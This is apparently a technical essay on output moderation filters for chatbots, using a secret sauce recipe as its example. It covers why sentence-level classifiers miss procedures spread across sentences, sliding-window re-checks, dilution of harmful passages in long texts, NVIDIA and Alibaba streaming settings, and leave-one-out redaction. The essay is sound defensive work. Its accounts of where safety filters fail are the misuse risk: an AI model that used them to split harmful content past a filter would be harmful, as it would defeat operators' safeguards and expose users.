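Exact ties between scores would become more common as the classifier improved, even if they are rare in practice. A perfect single-sentence classifier would score all eight sentences in the table 0, because each is harmless alone, so both lists would be 0, 0, 0, 0. Any difference between the two lists comes from something other than the harm of the separate sentences, such as a classifier's tendency to score cooking times slightly higher.

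That leftover information can still be useful, since a run of slightly raised scores on a sensitive subject might be a good reason to read the sentences together. The argument shows only that no function of the separate scores can be right about every text. A function that is often right may be worth using as a first check.

Mei and colleagues make a similar claim about the tokens in a sentence when they explain the need for HiddenGuard, their token-redacting system. They write that no function of the tokens' scores equals the probability that the sentence is harmful. They make the same claim about any set of tokens.

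They don't prove this, although they prove several other claims in their appendix. The claim is also too strong if read literally. If a sentence has a 0.3 probability of being harmful, a function that always returns 0.3 gives the right answer for that sentence. The argument from equal scores does support the weaker claim that no single function gives the right answer for every sentence, provided each score depends only on its own token.

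Many token-level filters don't meet that condition. Mei and colleagues apply their claim to all token scores, including those computed from a language model's hidden states. But the hidden state at a token reflects the tokens before it, so a score at "jar" in S8 could in principle depend on the onions in S4. HiddenGuard's router and the token-level Qwen3Guard also use other tokens, so the argument doesn't apply to them. A token-level filter can catch the recipe if each score draws on enough of the text, but one that reads and scores each sentence alone can't.

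### Secrets made of unclassified facts

Governments faced this problem long before chatbots existed. The US *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets rules for classifying national security information. An agency that writes a classified document must mark which portions are classified and which are not, much as a filter labels sentences. But section 1.7(e) lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the compilation reveals an association or relationship that meets the order's standards for classification and that the items don't reveal separately.

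These two conditions closely match the definition of an assembled procedure. Under the order, officials must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause, and they may not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need. An operator could reasonably apply the same limits to a filter that blocks sentences for what they convey together.

The clause is older than the 2009 order. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted the same wording from an earlier order when it reported that the US Navy had told its classifiers to pay more attention to compilations.

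Some classification specialists think it is a mistake to say that harmless parts can add up to a secret whole. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter that first appeared as an article in 1992, defends what the Department of Energy's staff sometimes call the keystone principle, that nobody should be able to divide classified information into parts that are all unclassified. On this view, the sauce company was wrong to treat all four sentences as harmless and should have picked at least one to protect.

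The chapter supports this with arithmetic. If releasing a Confidential item does 1 unit of damage and releasing an unclassified item does 0, then releasing any number of unclassified items does 0 damage in total. This assumes that the damage done by the whole is the sum of the damage done by its parts, which is false for recipes. None of the eight cookery sentences does damage alone, but four of them together reveal the method.

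A stronger argument in the chapter is that protecting a compilation is futile if an adversary can independently collect and combine the unclassified parts. In a 1976 case, the Defense Department had classified an index of unclassified report titles because the full list showed where its research was heading. A federal court ordered it to release every unclassified title, and the department then released the whole index.

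This argument also has some force against a sauce filter, since anyone can read cookery columns. But the chapter treats a compilation differently if the compiler has added something of substance, for example by using expert judgment to choose the items. The chatbot's answer does this by picking four tips from thousands and putting them in working order, whereas a township map copied from public land records adds nothing of substance. According to the chapter, trade secret law can also protect a unique combination of publicly known components if it gives a business an advantage, and this covers many recipes.

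Both sides have trouble deciding how many parts make a secret. The chapter repeats a hypothetical case in which the location of one American missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are classified, which leaves the status of 23 locations, or 498, unclear. A filter that scores sentences together uses a threshold to decide such cases, but recipes are more complicated because some steps matter more than others. An Old Quay sauce made without the three weeks in the jar would probably be closer to the original than one made without the onions.

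Some of the Atomic Energy Commission's production records revealed little individually, but enough of them together revealed important totals. In 1959, the Commission told classifiers to give so many of these records the higher classification that nobody could work out the totals from the rest.

### How often context changes a label

Most studies of whether context helps in judging rude and abusive comments test whether people or classifiers judge a comment differently when they can also see the comment it replies to. The results seem at first to show that reading more text hardly helps.

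In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) had two groups of annotators label 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group saw each comment alone, and the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. The groups gave different labels to only 13 comments (5.2%). The group that saw the context labelled nine of these toxic and four harmless.

The 5.2% is low mainly because most comments were labelled harmless with or without context. The group with context labelled only 16 comments toxic, but the group without it labelled nine of those 16 harmless. With so few toxic comments and three annotators per comment in each group, some of the changes may be due to chance, and nine out of 16 is a rough figure.

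Pavlopoulos and colleagues also trained several classifiers and found no evidence that access to the previous comment improved them. The training data came from 10,000 comments labelled with context and 10,000 others labelled without it. Only 151 and 59 of these, respectively, were toxic, so the classifiers had few examples from which to learn when context matters.

*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), a larger follow-up, covered 10,000 comments on news articles. The yes-or-no toxicity label stayed the same for 94.7% of them when annotators saw the previous comment. The share of annotators who called a comment toxic changed more often, falling for 24.3% of comments and rising for 9.6%. Different people labelled the comments with and without context, so some of these changes are ordinary disagreement.

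Xenos and colleagues then tested Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, with and without the previous comment. Adding that comment made no visible difference to the classifier's error across all comments, but it clearly reduced the error on those where context had changed the annotators' score by at least 0.2. An operator who tests a filter on everyday traffic could therefore conclude that reading more text is useless, even though it helps with the few answers that need it.

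Context had a bigger effect on Twitter. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had annotators label 8,018 tweets twice, once alone and once with the earlier tweets in the thread. The number labeled abusive fell from 1,472 (18%) to 800 (10%) when annotators saw the thread. In one example, the writer swears and says they are hanging up, but the thread shows that they are joking about a phone call someone else had just described. Swearing strongly predicted an abusive label when annotators saw the tweet alone, but only moderately when they saw the thread.

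Menini and colleagues also report that annotators called fewer tweets abusive when they saw the earlier tweets in the thread. The share fell from 20% to 12% for tweets with one earlier tweet, and from 14% to 6% for tweets with six or more. The drop was about eight percentage points whatever the length of the thread, so these figures don't show that a longer context has a larger effect.

Context made comments look worse in the Wikipedia study but milder in the two later studies, which covered news sites and Twitter. Menini and colleagues point out that the Wikipedia study used a different kind of discussion, showed annotators only one earlier comment and compared labels on 250 comments. The later studies are much larger, so they are probably the better guide to how people read insults.

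More text can also mislead a classifier. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied language models as toxicity labellers. Among news comments that human raters considered harmless, Anthropic's Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so Haiku wrongly found that discussions become more toxic as they go on. Showing it the previous comment raised this false increase among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level of the thread. A filter for instructions could have a similar weakness. If it treated cooking times as a warning sign, it might become more likely to flag a harmless recipe with every step it read.

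### Why instructions differ from insults

An insult usually does its harm in one message, and earlier messages mainly show whether the writer was joking. A recipe does its harm by informing the reader, and the information builds up step by step. People naturally write instructions as a series of short steps, so a procedure can build up across sentences even when nobody is trying to evade a filter.

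Context therefore tends to correct different errors in the two cases. On Twitter, it mostly cleared tweets that looked abusive because they contained a swear word. In the sauce answer, it should reveal harm that looked like ordinary advice. A toxicity filter that checks each message alone may be too strict, but it will still catch most open insults. If a recipe filter checks each sentence alone, it will miss the method no matter how strictly it defines a recipe, unless it also blocks ordinary cooking advice.

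The toxicity studies also label posts one at a time, even when annotators can see the thread. An annotator who has read S4 might still label S5 harmless, and would arguably be right. To find the recipe, the annotator would have to label S4, S5, S7 and S8 as one text. An operator therefore can't use low rates of changed labels in these studies to estimate how many procedures a sentence filter misses.

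The toxicity research does give a good reason not to add context to every check. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a comment alone, how much the previous comment would change people's judgment of it. When they used the model to pick 250 comments from a large collection, it found clearly more context-sensitive ones than random selection did. A similar model could pick out sentences that seem to be steps in a longer method, whether or not they seem harmful, so that only those are checked together. This would save little work on cookery questions, where nearly every sentence looks like a step, but it could avoid a second check on many other answers.

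## Re-checking the text with a sliding window

A filter can catch the Old Quay recipe only if it scores S4, S5, S7 and S8 as one text. A sliding window takes less computation than rescoring the whole answer after every sentence, especially when the answer is long. The filter scores W consecutive sentences together, moves forward by S sentences (the stride) and scores W sentences from there. With W = 6 and S = 2, it scores S1 to S6, then S3 to S8, then S5 to S10. Successive windows share W − S sentences, here four.

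### The algorithm

The filter still scores single sentences first, because that is the cheapest way to remove an open secret such as S3. It then runs the windows over what is left. For an answer of n sentences:

```
# 1. Score single sentences and redact
for i = 1 to n:
    if score(text[i]) ≥ η₁:
        text[i] = marker

# 2. Score windows of W sentences, every S sentences
start = 1
while start + W − 1 < n:
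    check(start, start + W − 1)
    start = start + S

# 3. Last check at the end of the text
check(max(1, n − W + 1), n)

check(a, b):
    if score(text[a] ... text[b]) ≥ η₂:
        report the window from a to b
```

The thresholds η₁ and η₂ can differ, since a score for six sentences isn't directly comparable with a score for one.

The last check always covers the final W sentences, even if it overlaps the previous window more than usual. If the sauce answer had an eleventh sentence, the last check would cover S6 to S11. Scoring the leftover sentence alone would take less compute, but it would split any procedure that ended there. An answer shorter than W sentences gets a single check of the whole text.

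A live system runs the loops at the same time. It scores each sentence as it ends and scores a window whenever enough new sentences have arrived. A flagged window means that something in its W sentences is wrong, but doesn't identify which sentences to remove.

### Original or redacted text

The algorithm scores the redacted text. The table shows why, using invented scores with W = 6, S = 2, and a threshold of 0.50.

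| Window | Recipe steps in it | Score, original text | Score, redacted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 to S6 | S4, S5 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| S3 to S8 | S4, S5, S7, S8 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| S5 to S10 | S5, S7, S8 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

If the filter re-checks the original text, it flags the window from S1 to S6 because of S3, which it has already removed, and it might then cut harmless sentences from that window. It flags only the window with all four steps when it re-checks the redacted text. The redacted text's score also matters more because that is the text the user will receive.

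But redaction can remove evidence. S3 shows that the answer is about a secret recipe. Without it, S4 to S8 could be advice on onion chutney, and the classifier's score may be too low. A marker such as "(One sentence removed: confidential recipe.)" keeps some of that evidence. The filter can give the classifier this marker even if the user sees a vaguer one, and it can add the user's question to each window.

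In the pseudocode, the marker takes the removed sentence's position, so the sentence numbers stay stable and the log is easier to follow. The filter could instead close the gap and count only the sentences it delivers. Suppose it had wrongly removed S6 as well as S3. If the markers kept their positions, the four steps would still run from position 4 to position 8, too far apart for a window of four. If the filter closed the gaps, the steps would fill positions 3 to 6, and a filter with W = 4 and S = 2 would score exactly those four sentences together.

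Closing the gaps is probably better for detection, because the reader also sees the steps side by side. The examples below keep S3's place so that the numbers stay the same.

### The longest procedure that is certain to fit

Windows start at sentences 1, 1 + S, 1 + 2S and so on. Let a procedure begin at sentence p and span L sentences, counting any filler between its first and last steps. Consider the last window that starts at or before p, and say it starts d sentences earlier. Then d is at most S − 1, because otherwise the next window would also start at or before p. The window has W − d sentences left from p onwards, so the procedure fits if L ≤ W − d. In the worst case d = S − 1, which gives

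L ≤ W − S + 1

That is the overlap plus one. No other window does better, because earlier windows end sooner and later ones miss the first step. Near the end of the text, where no further regular windows start, the last check serves the same purpose.

The four steps of the sauce recipe run from S4 to S8, so L = 5. With W = 4 and S = 2, the filter reads S1 to S4, S3 to S6, S5 to S8 and S7 to S10. These windows contain one, two, three and two of the steps, and no four-sentence window can contain all of them. With W = 6 and S = 2, the rule guarantees that any five consecutive sentences fall within one window, and the window from S3 to S8 contains all four steps.

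A procedure slightly longer than the guaranteed length may still fit in one window, depending on where it starts. If its length L is between W − S + 1 and W, it fits from a fraction (W − L + 1) / S of starting positions. With W = 6 and S = 2, a six-sentence procedure fits only if it begins at an odd-numbered sentence, so the filter reads half of such procedures whole.

The rule guarantees only that the classifier reads all the steps together. The classifier may still score them too low. It may also flag an incomplete recipe, so a filter with W = 4 might catch the sauce method from the three steps in S5 to S8, but an operator can't rely on that.

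To choose W, an operator can count the sentences from the first step to the last in known harmful answers, pick an L that covers most of those answers, and set W = L + S − 1. The count includes filler, so four steps would span seven sentences if the model put one friendly remark between every two steps. Some procedures run through an entire long answer, and only a check of the whole text is certain to cover all their steps.

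### What the windows cost

For an answer of at least W sentences, the number of windows is

m = ⌈(n − W) / S⌉ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. The filter reads m × W sentences, on top of the n sentences it has already read one at a time. The table gives the additional reading for the ten-sentence sauce answer.

| Setting | Longest span certain to fit | Checks | Sentences read | Does any check hold all four steps? |
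|---|---|---|---|---|
| W = 4, S = 2 | 3 | 4 | 16 | no |
| W = 6, S = 2 | 5 | 3 | 18 | yes |
| W = 5, S = 1 | 5 | 6 | 30 | yes |
| Whole prefix after each sentence | any | 10 | 55 | yes |

Widening the window from W = 4 to W = 6 lets the filter catch the recipe and adds only two sentences to the total it reads. W = 5 with S = 1 gives the same guarantee as W = 6 with S = 2, but the filter reads two-thirds more sentences. For a fixed L, the filter reads each sentence about 1 + (L − 1) / S times. With L = 5, it reads each sentence five times at S = 1, three times at S = 2 and twice at S = 4. A longer stride requires a wider window and a longer wait between checks.

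The gap grows with the length of the answer. For a 100-sentence answer, the filter reads 288 sentences with W = 6 and S = 2, 480 with W = 5 and S = 1, and 5,050 (1 + 2 + ... + 100) if it rereads the whole prefix after each new sentence. The last figure assumes that the filter starts from scratch each time. A filter that can reuse its earlier computation does much less work.

### False alarms from repeated checks

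The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of windows checked, as it does with any repeated check. If each check wrongly flags a harmless window with probability α, m independent checks raise at least one false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ. A 36-sentence answer has 16 windows when each window covers W = 6 sentences and starts S = 2 sentences after the last, so with α = 0.5% the chance is again 7.7%.

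Overlapping windows are not independent, so the true figure is usually lower. If S10, which mentions refilling bottles, pushes one window over the threshold, it will probably do the same to the next window that contains it. At these settings, each sentence in the middle of a long answer appears in three windows. The 16 checks produce an average of 16 × 0.005 = 0.08 false alarms per harmless answer, whether or not the alarms are correlated. If false alarms always came in threes, only 0.08 / 3 = 2.7% of harmless answers would have any.

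The share of harmless answers with a false alarm can't exceed the same average, mα, which is 8% here, regardless of how the windows depend on each other. It also can't be lower than α, because a fraction α of harmless answers is flagged at any one position. So the true rate is between 0.5% and 8%, which is too wide a range for setting a threshold.

An operator could conservatively assume that the windows are independent. With 16 windows, each check would then need a false-alarm rate of about 0.03% to keep false alarms to 0.5% of answers. If the real windows overlap heavily, the resulting threshold is stricter than necessary and the filter misses procedures it could have caught.

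A better method is to calibrate on whole answers, which accounts for the overlap between windows without having to model it. The operator runs a large collection of harmless answers through the complete filter, including the redaction step, and records the highest window score in each. The filter flags an answer exactly when that score reaches η₂. With 10,000 harmless answers and a target of 0.5%, the operator sets η₂ so that 50 of the recorded scores reach it. With only 1,000 answers, the threshold would depend on five of them, and a different sample could give a very different value. If the target covers the whole filter, the count must also include answers from which the filter wrongly removed a single sentence.

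The collection should have the same mix of lengths as real traffic, because long answers have more windows. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) show that a threshold set on short texts can produce many more false positives on long ones. They tested probes, small classifiers that use a model's hidden states, on prompts to Google's Gemini. One probe that took the highest token scores in a prompt wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and 7.8% of harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. For a larger probe of the same design, the rate rose from 1.1% to 82%. The long prompts are far longer than any chatbot answer, but a milder form of the problem could appear between a three-sentence reply and a three-page one.

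#### Requiring several windows to agree

The filter could also wait for more than one flagged window before acting. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) used a related idea to train a probe in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. During training, the verdict on an exchange depends on the average of its eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, so one alarming technical term has less influence. They report a detection rate 35.55% higher than that of strong earlier streaming probes at thresholds that flag 1% of harmless exchanges.

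Their windows move one token at a time, though, so the eight highest-scoring windows could all come from the same stretch of 23 tokens. An additional training penalty also favours evidence that is consistent between neighbouring windows in harmless text. The result supports ignoring brief spikes in the score, but it is weaker support for requiring evidence from separate parts of an answer.

For sentence windows, requiring two windows to agree takes more overlap. A procedure is certain to fit inside two windows only if L ≤ W − 2S + 1, and even then it may fit in only one near the ends of the answer. With W = 6 and S = 2, the limit is three sentences. The sauce recipe fits in only one window, so a filter that required two complete readings would miss it. W would have to rise to 8 to catch it with S = 2.

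### Why a wide window can miss a short passage

A wider window can fit longer procedures, but it also surrounds a short harmful passage with more harmless text. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured this effect in *LongGuard* by placing a harmful prompt or answer inside neutral Wikipedia text and increasing the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 13 guard models, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting. The table shows the percentage of harmful samples that four of the models caught.

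| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict | 84.6 | 79.8 | 68.7 | 18.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 14.5 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 0.1 |

To test whether length alone caused the drop, Chen and colleagues ran a control that filled the whole text with copies of the harmful sample. Detection fell from 85% to 68% in the control and from 76% to 25% with neutral filler, so most of the loss came from dilution.

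The study also measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input. As the text grew, the attention on the harmful passage when the model gave its verdict fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier value in all six models examined. Hiding everything except the harmful passage raised detection from 48% to 70%. Keeping an equal amount of filler instead lowered it to 24%, so shortening the text helps only if the harmful part stays in.

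Dilution also affects models that pick out individual harmful sentences. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) held the number of harmful sentences constant while adding harmless ones. The models found fewer of the harmful sentences, and a smaller share of the sentences they picked were harmful.

The window from S3 to S8 has only 80 words, so dilution is probably a minor problem there, but it matters more in windows of several hundred words. Llama Guard 3 lost over 40% of its detections between 256 and 1,024 words, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard hardly changed, so operators have to measure the effect on their own classifier.

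A passage's position can also matter. In long texts, the models caught harmful answers most often when they came before all the filler, but caught those at the very end no more often than those in the middle. At 256 words, the average for the two ends was only 0.1 percentage points above the average for the middle, so position probably matters little in short windows.

Some classifiers instead fail on long texts because they learned from short ones. *kNNGuard* is a filter that compares a prompt's hidden states with those of stored examples. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) found that when the stored examples had at most 256 tokens, one version of the filter did little better than chance on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, scoring 0.51 to 0.60 on a measure where guessing gets 0.50. A window should therefore be about as long as the texts used to build the classifier.

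#### What short pieces gain and cost

Chen and colleagues' simplest remedy was to cut the text into separate pieces and flag the whole text if the model flagged any piece. The table gives averages over six guard models, with F1 as a percentage and the number of pieces in brackets.

| Text length | F1, whole text | F1, 128-word pieces | F1, 512-word pieces | False positives, 128-word pieces | False positives, 512-word pieces |
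|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 82.7 | 81.9 | 81.7 | 17.8% (2) | 14.2% (1) |
| 1,024 words | 73.8 | 79.9 | 77.8 | 24.9% (8) | 16.6% (2) |
| 4,096 words | 59.8 | 79.8 | 78.2 | 35.2% (32) | 22.2% (8) |
| 32,768 words | 40.2 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 57.7% (256) | 34.9% (64) |

Splitting 256-word texts into pieces brought no benefit. Splitting helped a great deal for texts of 1,024 words or more, but false positives rose with every additional piece. The 512-word pieces gave nearly the same F1 as the 128-word pieces with far fewer false positives, which is a good reason not to make windows as short as possible.

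These false-alarm rates rise much more slowly than the formula for independent checks predicts. One piece had a rate of 14.2%, so eight independent pieces would have a rate of 71%, but the measured rate was 22%. The pieces didn't overlap, so overlap can't explain the difference. A likelier reason is that Chen and colleagues had already discarded every Wikipedia passage that any of several guard models flagged. Most of the added pieces were therefore unusually safe, and ordinary harmless text would probably cause more false alarms.

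The harmful samples were also complete prompts or answers, most of which a classifier could recognise without the surrounding text. The experiment therefore provides a lot of evidence about dilution but very little about harmful procedures assembled from several parts of a text. Checking the text in short, separate pieces could easily split such a procedure.

#### Two sizes together

A narrow window suits a harmful passage of two or three sentences, and a wide one suits a procedure spread over many. An operator who expects both can use two window sizes. For the sauce answer, W = 6 and S = 2 means reading 18 sentences, and adding a second pass with W = 3 and S = 1 means reading 24 more. The total of 42 is still below the 55 for rereading the prefix, and the saving grows in longer answers.

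Each window size needs its own threshold, because harmful passages score lower in wide windows, where more harmless text dilutes them. The operator can divide the false-alarm allowance between the sizes, for example 0.3% of answers for narrow windows and 0.2% for wide ones. The combined rate then can't exceed 0.5%, regardless of how often both sizes flag the same answer.

There is little direct evidence for using two window sizes. Chen and colleagues' full system first checks the whole text and, if that check flags nothing, usually checks it again in pieces. Across five test collections, keeping the whole-text verdict raised the average score only from 83.44 to 83.56. But a wide window is most useful when harm is spread across the text, and their samples were mostly compact.

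### NVIDIA's chunks and Alibaba's segments

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to chatbots, checks text in a sliding window measured in tokens. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, `chunk_size` sets how many new tokens accumulate before a check, and `context_size` sets how many earlier tokens each check includes. With the defaults of 200 and 50, the first check covers tokens 1 to 200, and the next covers tokens 151 to 400.

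In the terms used above, the stride is 200 tokens, the overlap is 50, and every window after the first has W = 250, so the longest passage certain to fit in one check is 51 tokens. The same rule applies to the sample settings NVIDIA also gives for speed and for safety.

| Sample setting | New tokens per check | Reread tokens | Longest span certain to fit | Tokens read per new token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
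| Default | 200 | 50 | 51 | 1.25 |
| Low latency | 50 | 20 | 21 | 1.40 |
| Safety first | 300 | 75 | 76 | 1.25 |

S4 to S8 total 70 words, or perhaps 80 tokens, so none of these settings guarantees that a single check will contain the whole method. At the default setting, the whole sauce answer would probably fit in the first chunk. But if the recipe were part of a much longer answer, the filter would split it at 29 out of 200 starting positions, or about one in seven.

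NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for better context and warns that 128-token chunks, though faster, may miss violations that cross from one chunk to the next. The coverage rule partly supports this. With 50 reread tokens, any passage of up to 51 tokens will appear whole in some window, whatever the chunk size, but smaller chunks put more boundaries in the text. An 80-token recipe would be split at 14.5% of possible positions with 200-token chunks and at 23% with 128-token chunks.

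Another solution, which takes less compute, is to reread more. Raising `context_size` from 50 to 79 would guarantee 80 tokens, and the filter would read about 1.4 tokens for each new one instead of 1.25.

The code behind these settings closely follows the algorithm above. The `RollingBuffer` class in NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.rails.llm.buffer* collects new tokens, passes them on with the earlier context, keeps the last few for the next round and passes on whatever remains when the answer ends. The class has its own defaults of ten new tokens and five reread ones, so a developer who uses it directly without changing them gets a guarantee of six tokens, hardly enough for a phrase. NeMo ends the answer when a check fails, so it doesn't need to choose sentences to remove.

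Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* describes two ways of dividing an answer. In the simpler one, the application sends every N characters as a separate batch. Since the batches don't overlap, a boundary can split any phrase. In the sliding version, the application sends the latest N characters after every X new ones, so any passage of up to N − X + 1 characters appears whole in at least one batch. With N = 600 and X = 200, for example, the limit is 401 characters, close to the length of S4 to S8.

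According to the page, the sliding version improves accuracy and shortens the wait users notice. The wait is presumably shorter because X can be much smaller than N. But the page recommends its fast service, meant for checks under 100 milliseconds, for the batches without overlap. Applications also have to send an identifier that connects the segments of one exchange, along with a `done` flag for the last segment.

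Some developers will reach Alibaba's filter through a gateway, a program that passes requests between applications and services. Apache APISIX's *ai aliyun content moderation* documents a plug-in for one such gateway. In real-time mode, the plug-in sends batches of at most 128 bytes by default. Most Chinese characters take three bytes in the usual encoding, so a full batch holds about 42 of them.

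Another Alibaba service joins the fragments itself. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Text moderation for streaming output from a language model*, the application sends each new fragment with a session number, and the service checks it together with the earlier ones. For short answers, this works as a prefix check. The page lists the limit on the joined text as 5,000 characters in one place and 2,000 in another, so a developer would have to test the service to find the actual limit.

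Alibaba charges for this service by the call, so the cost depends mainly on the stride, and rereading earlier text adds no charge. Its example is a model that writes 864 million tokens a day and costs about 207,000 yuan a month to run. Checking every 200 tokens would add about 97,200 yuan a month, and checking every 500 tokens would add about 38,800. These figures assume a price of 7.5 yuan per 10,000 calls, but the same page lists 15 yuan for the service designed for language-model output. At that price, checking every 200 tokens would cost 194,400 yuan a month, nearly as much as running the model.

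Customers with heavy traffic can instead rent a fixed capacity. According to the page, 1,000 checks a second cost about 33,300 yuan a month and allow a check every three to five tokens. But by the page's traffic figures, the model generates 10,000 tokens a second, which works out to one check every ten tokens. That is still far more frequent than either pay-per-call option, and it costs less.

### Testing the two steps together

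No published test appears to combine sentence redaction with window re-checking. The closest studies each cover one part of the problem. Arunagiri and colleagues redact documents chunk by chunk and then merge the chunks, but they measure results on passages that are sensitive under a written rule. *RedacBench* (2026) likewise tests how well models mask whatever breaks a security policy while keeping as much of the rest as possible. Mei and colleagues score their system on continuous runs of harmful tokens, whereas a line of filler interrupts the sauce recipe. Chen and colleagues test ways to split long texts but don't redact anything.

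An operator would therefore have to run the comparison. It needs answers in which annotators have marked both single harmful sentences and groups of sentences that are harmful together. The operator can then test sentence redaction alone, windows alone and the two combined, with thresholds set so that all three flag the same share of harmless answers. The results should include how many complete procedures reach the user and how many harmless sentences are lost. The harmless answers should include collections of unrelated tips, like the four from the newspaper's cookery page. Without them, a classifier that flags any six sentences about cooking could get an excellent result.

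## Choosing which sentences to remove from a flagged window

A flag on the window from S3 to S8 shows only that those sentences together score too high. The filter has already masked S3, so it must choose among S4 to S8. The table compares four rules for choosing, assuming that the user hasn't received anything yet and that the window from S1 to S6 has already passed.

| Rule | Removed | Method steps left | Advice left for the buyer |
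|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole window | S4 to S8 | none | S1 and S10 |
| Remove the newest sentence | S8 | S4, S5, S7 | S1 and S10 |
| Remove the sentence whose absence lowers the score most | S7 | S4, S5, S8 | S1 and S10 |
| Withhold the rest of the answer | S7 to S10 | S4, S5 | S1 |

Removing the whole window works best here, but partly by luck. It deletes only one harmless sentence, S6, and the remaining four sentences read as a short answer about spotting counterfeits. If the model had put the advice about bottle caps between S5 and S7, the rule would have deleted that too. With a window of 250 tokens, it could delete a paragraph or two of useful text. It also leaves in any steps that fall outside the flagged window.

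One reason to remove the newest sentence is that the previous window passed, so the new text must have raised the score. The rule also suits a live answer, because the user may already have read the earlier sentences. But S8 is only the last of four steps, and the window still scores above the threshold without it. The newest sentence may also be harmless. If S10's mention of refilled bottles pushed a window over the threshold, the rule would delete S10's advice and leave the recipe in the text.

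Withholding the rest makes sense when the model has started a long procedure, because more steps will probably follow. The buyer loses S10 and anything else useful the model would have written later. The cook keeps S4 and S5, which had already passed, but doesn't learn about the blending or the three weeks in the jar.

### Leaving out one sentence at a time

The third rule measures how much each sentence contributes to the score. Let A be the window and A₋ᵢ the same window with sentence i masked. The drop for sentence i is

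dᵢ = f(A) − f(A₋ᵢ)

The filter masks the sentence whose removal lowers the window's score the most, and repeats this if the score still reaches the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.50 and a classifier scores the window at 0.86 with sentence S3 already masked, the filter masks another sentence.

| Sentence left out | Score of the rest | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| S4, onions in butter | 0.64 | 0.22 |
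| S5, vinegar in the pan | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| S6, filler | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| S7, warming before blending | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| S8, three weeks in a jar | 0.67 | 0.19 |

Masking S7 lowers the score to 0.41, so the filter stops after one removal. The user still gets three of the four steps and can guess most of the fourth, because S8 begins "A blended sauce". The user misses only the five minutes of warming and the hint about something soft and sticky.

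In the illustrative model used earlier, a step has a 50% chance of success with half its detail and a 95% chance when fully described. Removing S7 therefore cuts the cook's chance of getting all four steps right from 81% to 43%. The filter hasn't withheld the method, even though the window now passes the classifier.

This kind of failure is more likely because the filter tries five shortened versions of a harmful text and keeps the one with the lowest score. If the scores contain random error, the lowest of the five is also the most likely to be too low, and trying more versions makes the problem worse.

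The rule can also miss a step that the model states twice. If the answer also contained "Warm the mixture before it goes into the blender", removing either sentence alone would barely change the score, so both would appear unimportant. Removing sentences in pairs would reveal this, but would take ten more checks for five sentences. Testing every possible group takes 31 checks for five sentences and over a billion for thirty.

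### Re-checking until the filter flags nothing

Removing a sentence changes every window that contains it. The filter already has the new score for S3 to S8, but it must also score S5 to S10 without S7. Removing a sentence doesn't always lower a window's score. In the table, removing S6 raised it, which can happen when harmless text no longer dilutes the harmful part. If the filter closes gaps instead of leaving markers in place, it must also rebuild the later windows, because sentences that were too far apart to share a window may now do so.

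The process always ends because each round removes at least one sentence and removed sentences never return. An answer of n sentences therefore takes at most n rounds. In the worst case, only markers are left. The program needs an explicit instruction to stop there, since a classifier might flag five markers in a row that all mention a confidential recipe.

This guarantee doesn't hold if the filter rewrites sentences instead of removing them. The classifier can flag a rewritten sentence again, and the number of sentences never falls. The guarantee holds again if the filter limits rewrites and then deletes any sentence that is still flagged.

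This procedure adds a modest amount of computation. A window with m unmasked sentences needs m checks in the first round, m − 1 in the second and so on, for a total of at most m(m + 1)/2. For the five candidates here, the maximum is 15 checks, although this example needed only five. The filter runs these extra checks only for flagged windows.

### A stricter stopping rule

The filter can remove more of the recipe if it uses a lower threshold for stopping than for flagging. Suppose the score falls from 0.41 to 0.23 when the filter also removes S4, and to 0.10 when it then removes S8. With a stopping threshold of 0.20, the filter removes both sentences and leaves only the vinegar tip and the filler. But when the original flag was a false alarm, the lower threshold makes the filter delete more harmless text.

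The filter could instead use the five drops to look for all the steps at once. If it removed every sentence with a drop of at least 0.10, it would take out S4, S5, S7 and S8 and keep S6. It would use the same scores as before but would not stop at the first removal that lets the window pass the classifier. This version still misses repeated steps, and it may delete a defensive sentence that shares vocabulary with the recipe.

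Neither version directly measures how much of the method is left. To guarantee that at most one of the four steps gets through, an operator needs a way to recognise steps, such as a model that lists them. The filter also needs a final check by a classifier that wasn't used to choose the removals, because the first classifier's errors have already affected which sentences were removed. In a stricter check, a language model would try to write out the method from the redacted answer, and the filter would remove more text if the model succeeded.

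### How well the score finds the evidence

*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) tested a rule much like the third one on conversations instead of answers. They masked each of the user's messages in turn and ranked them by how much a classifier's score for the whole conversation fell. They compared this method with MTAG-Probe, a model they had trained to mark the messages and words behind an unsafe outcome.

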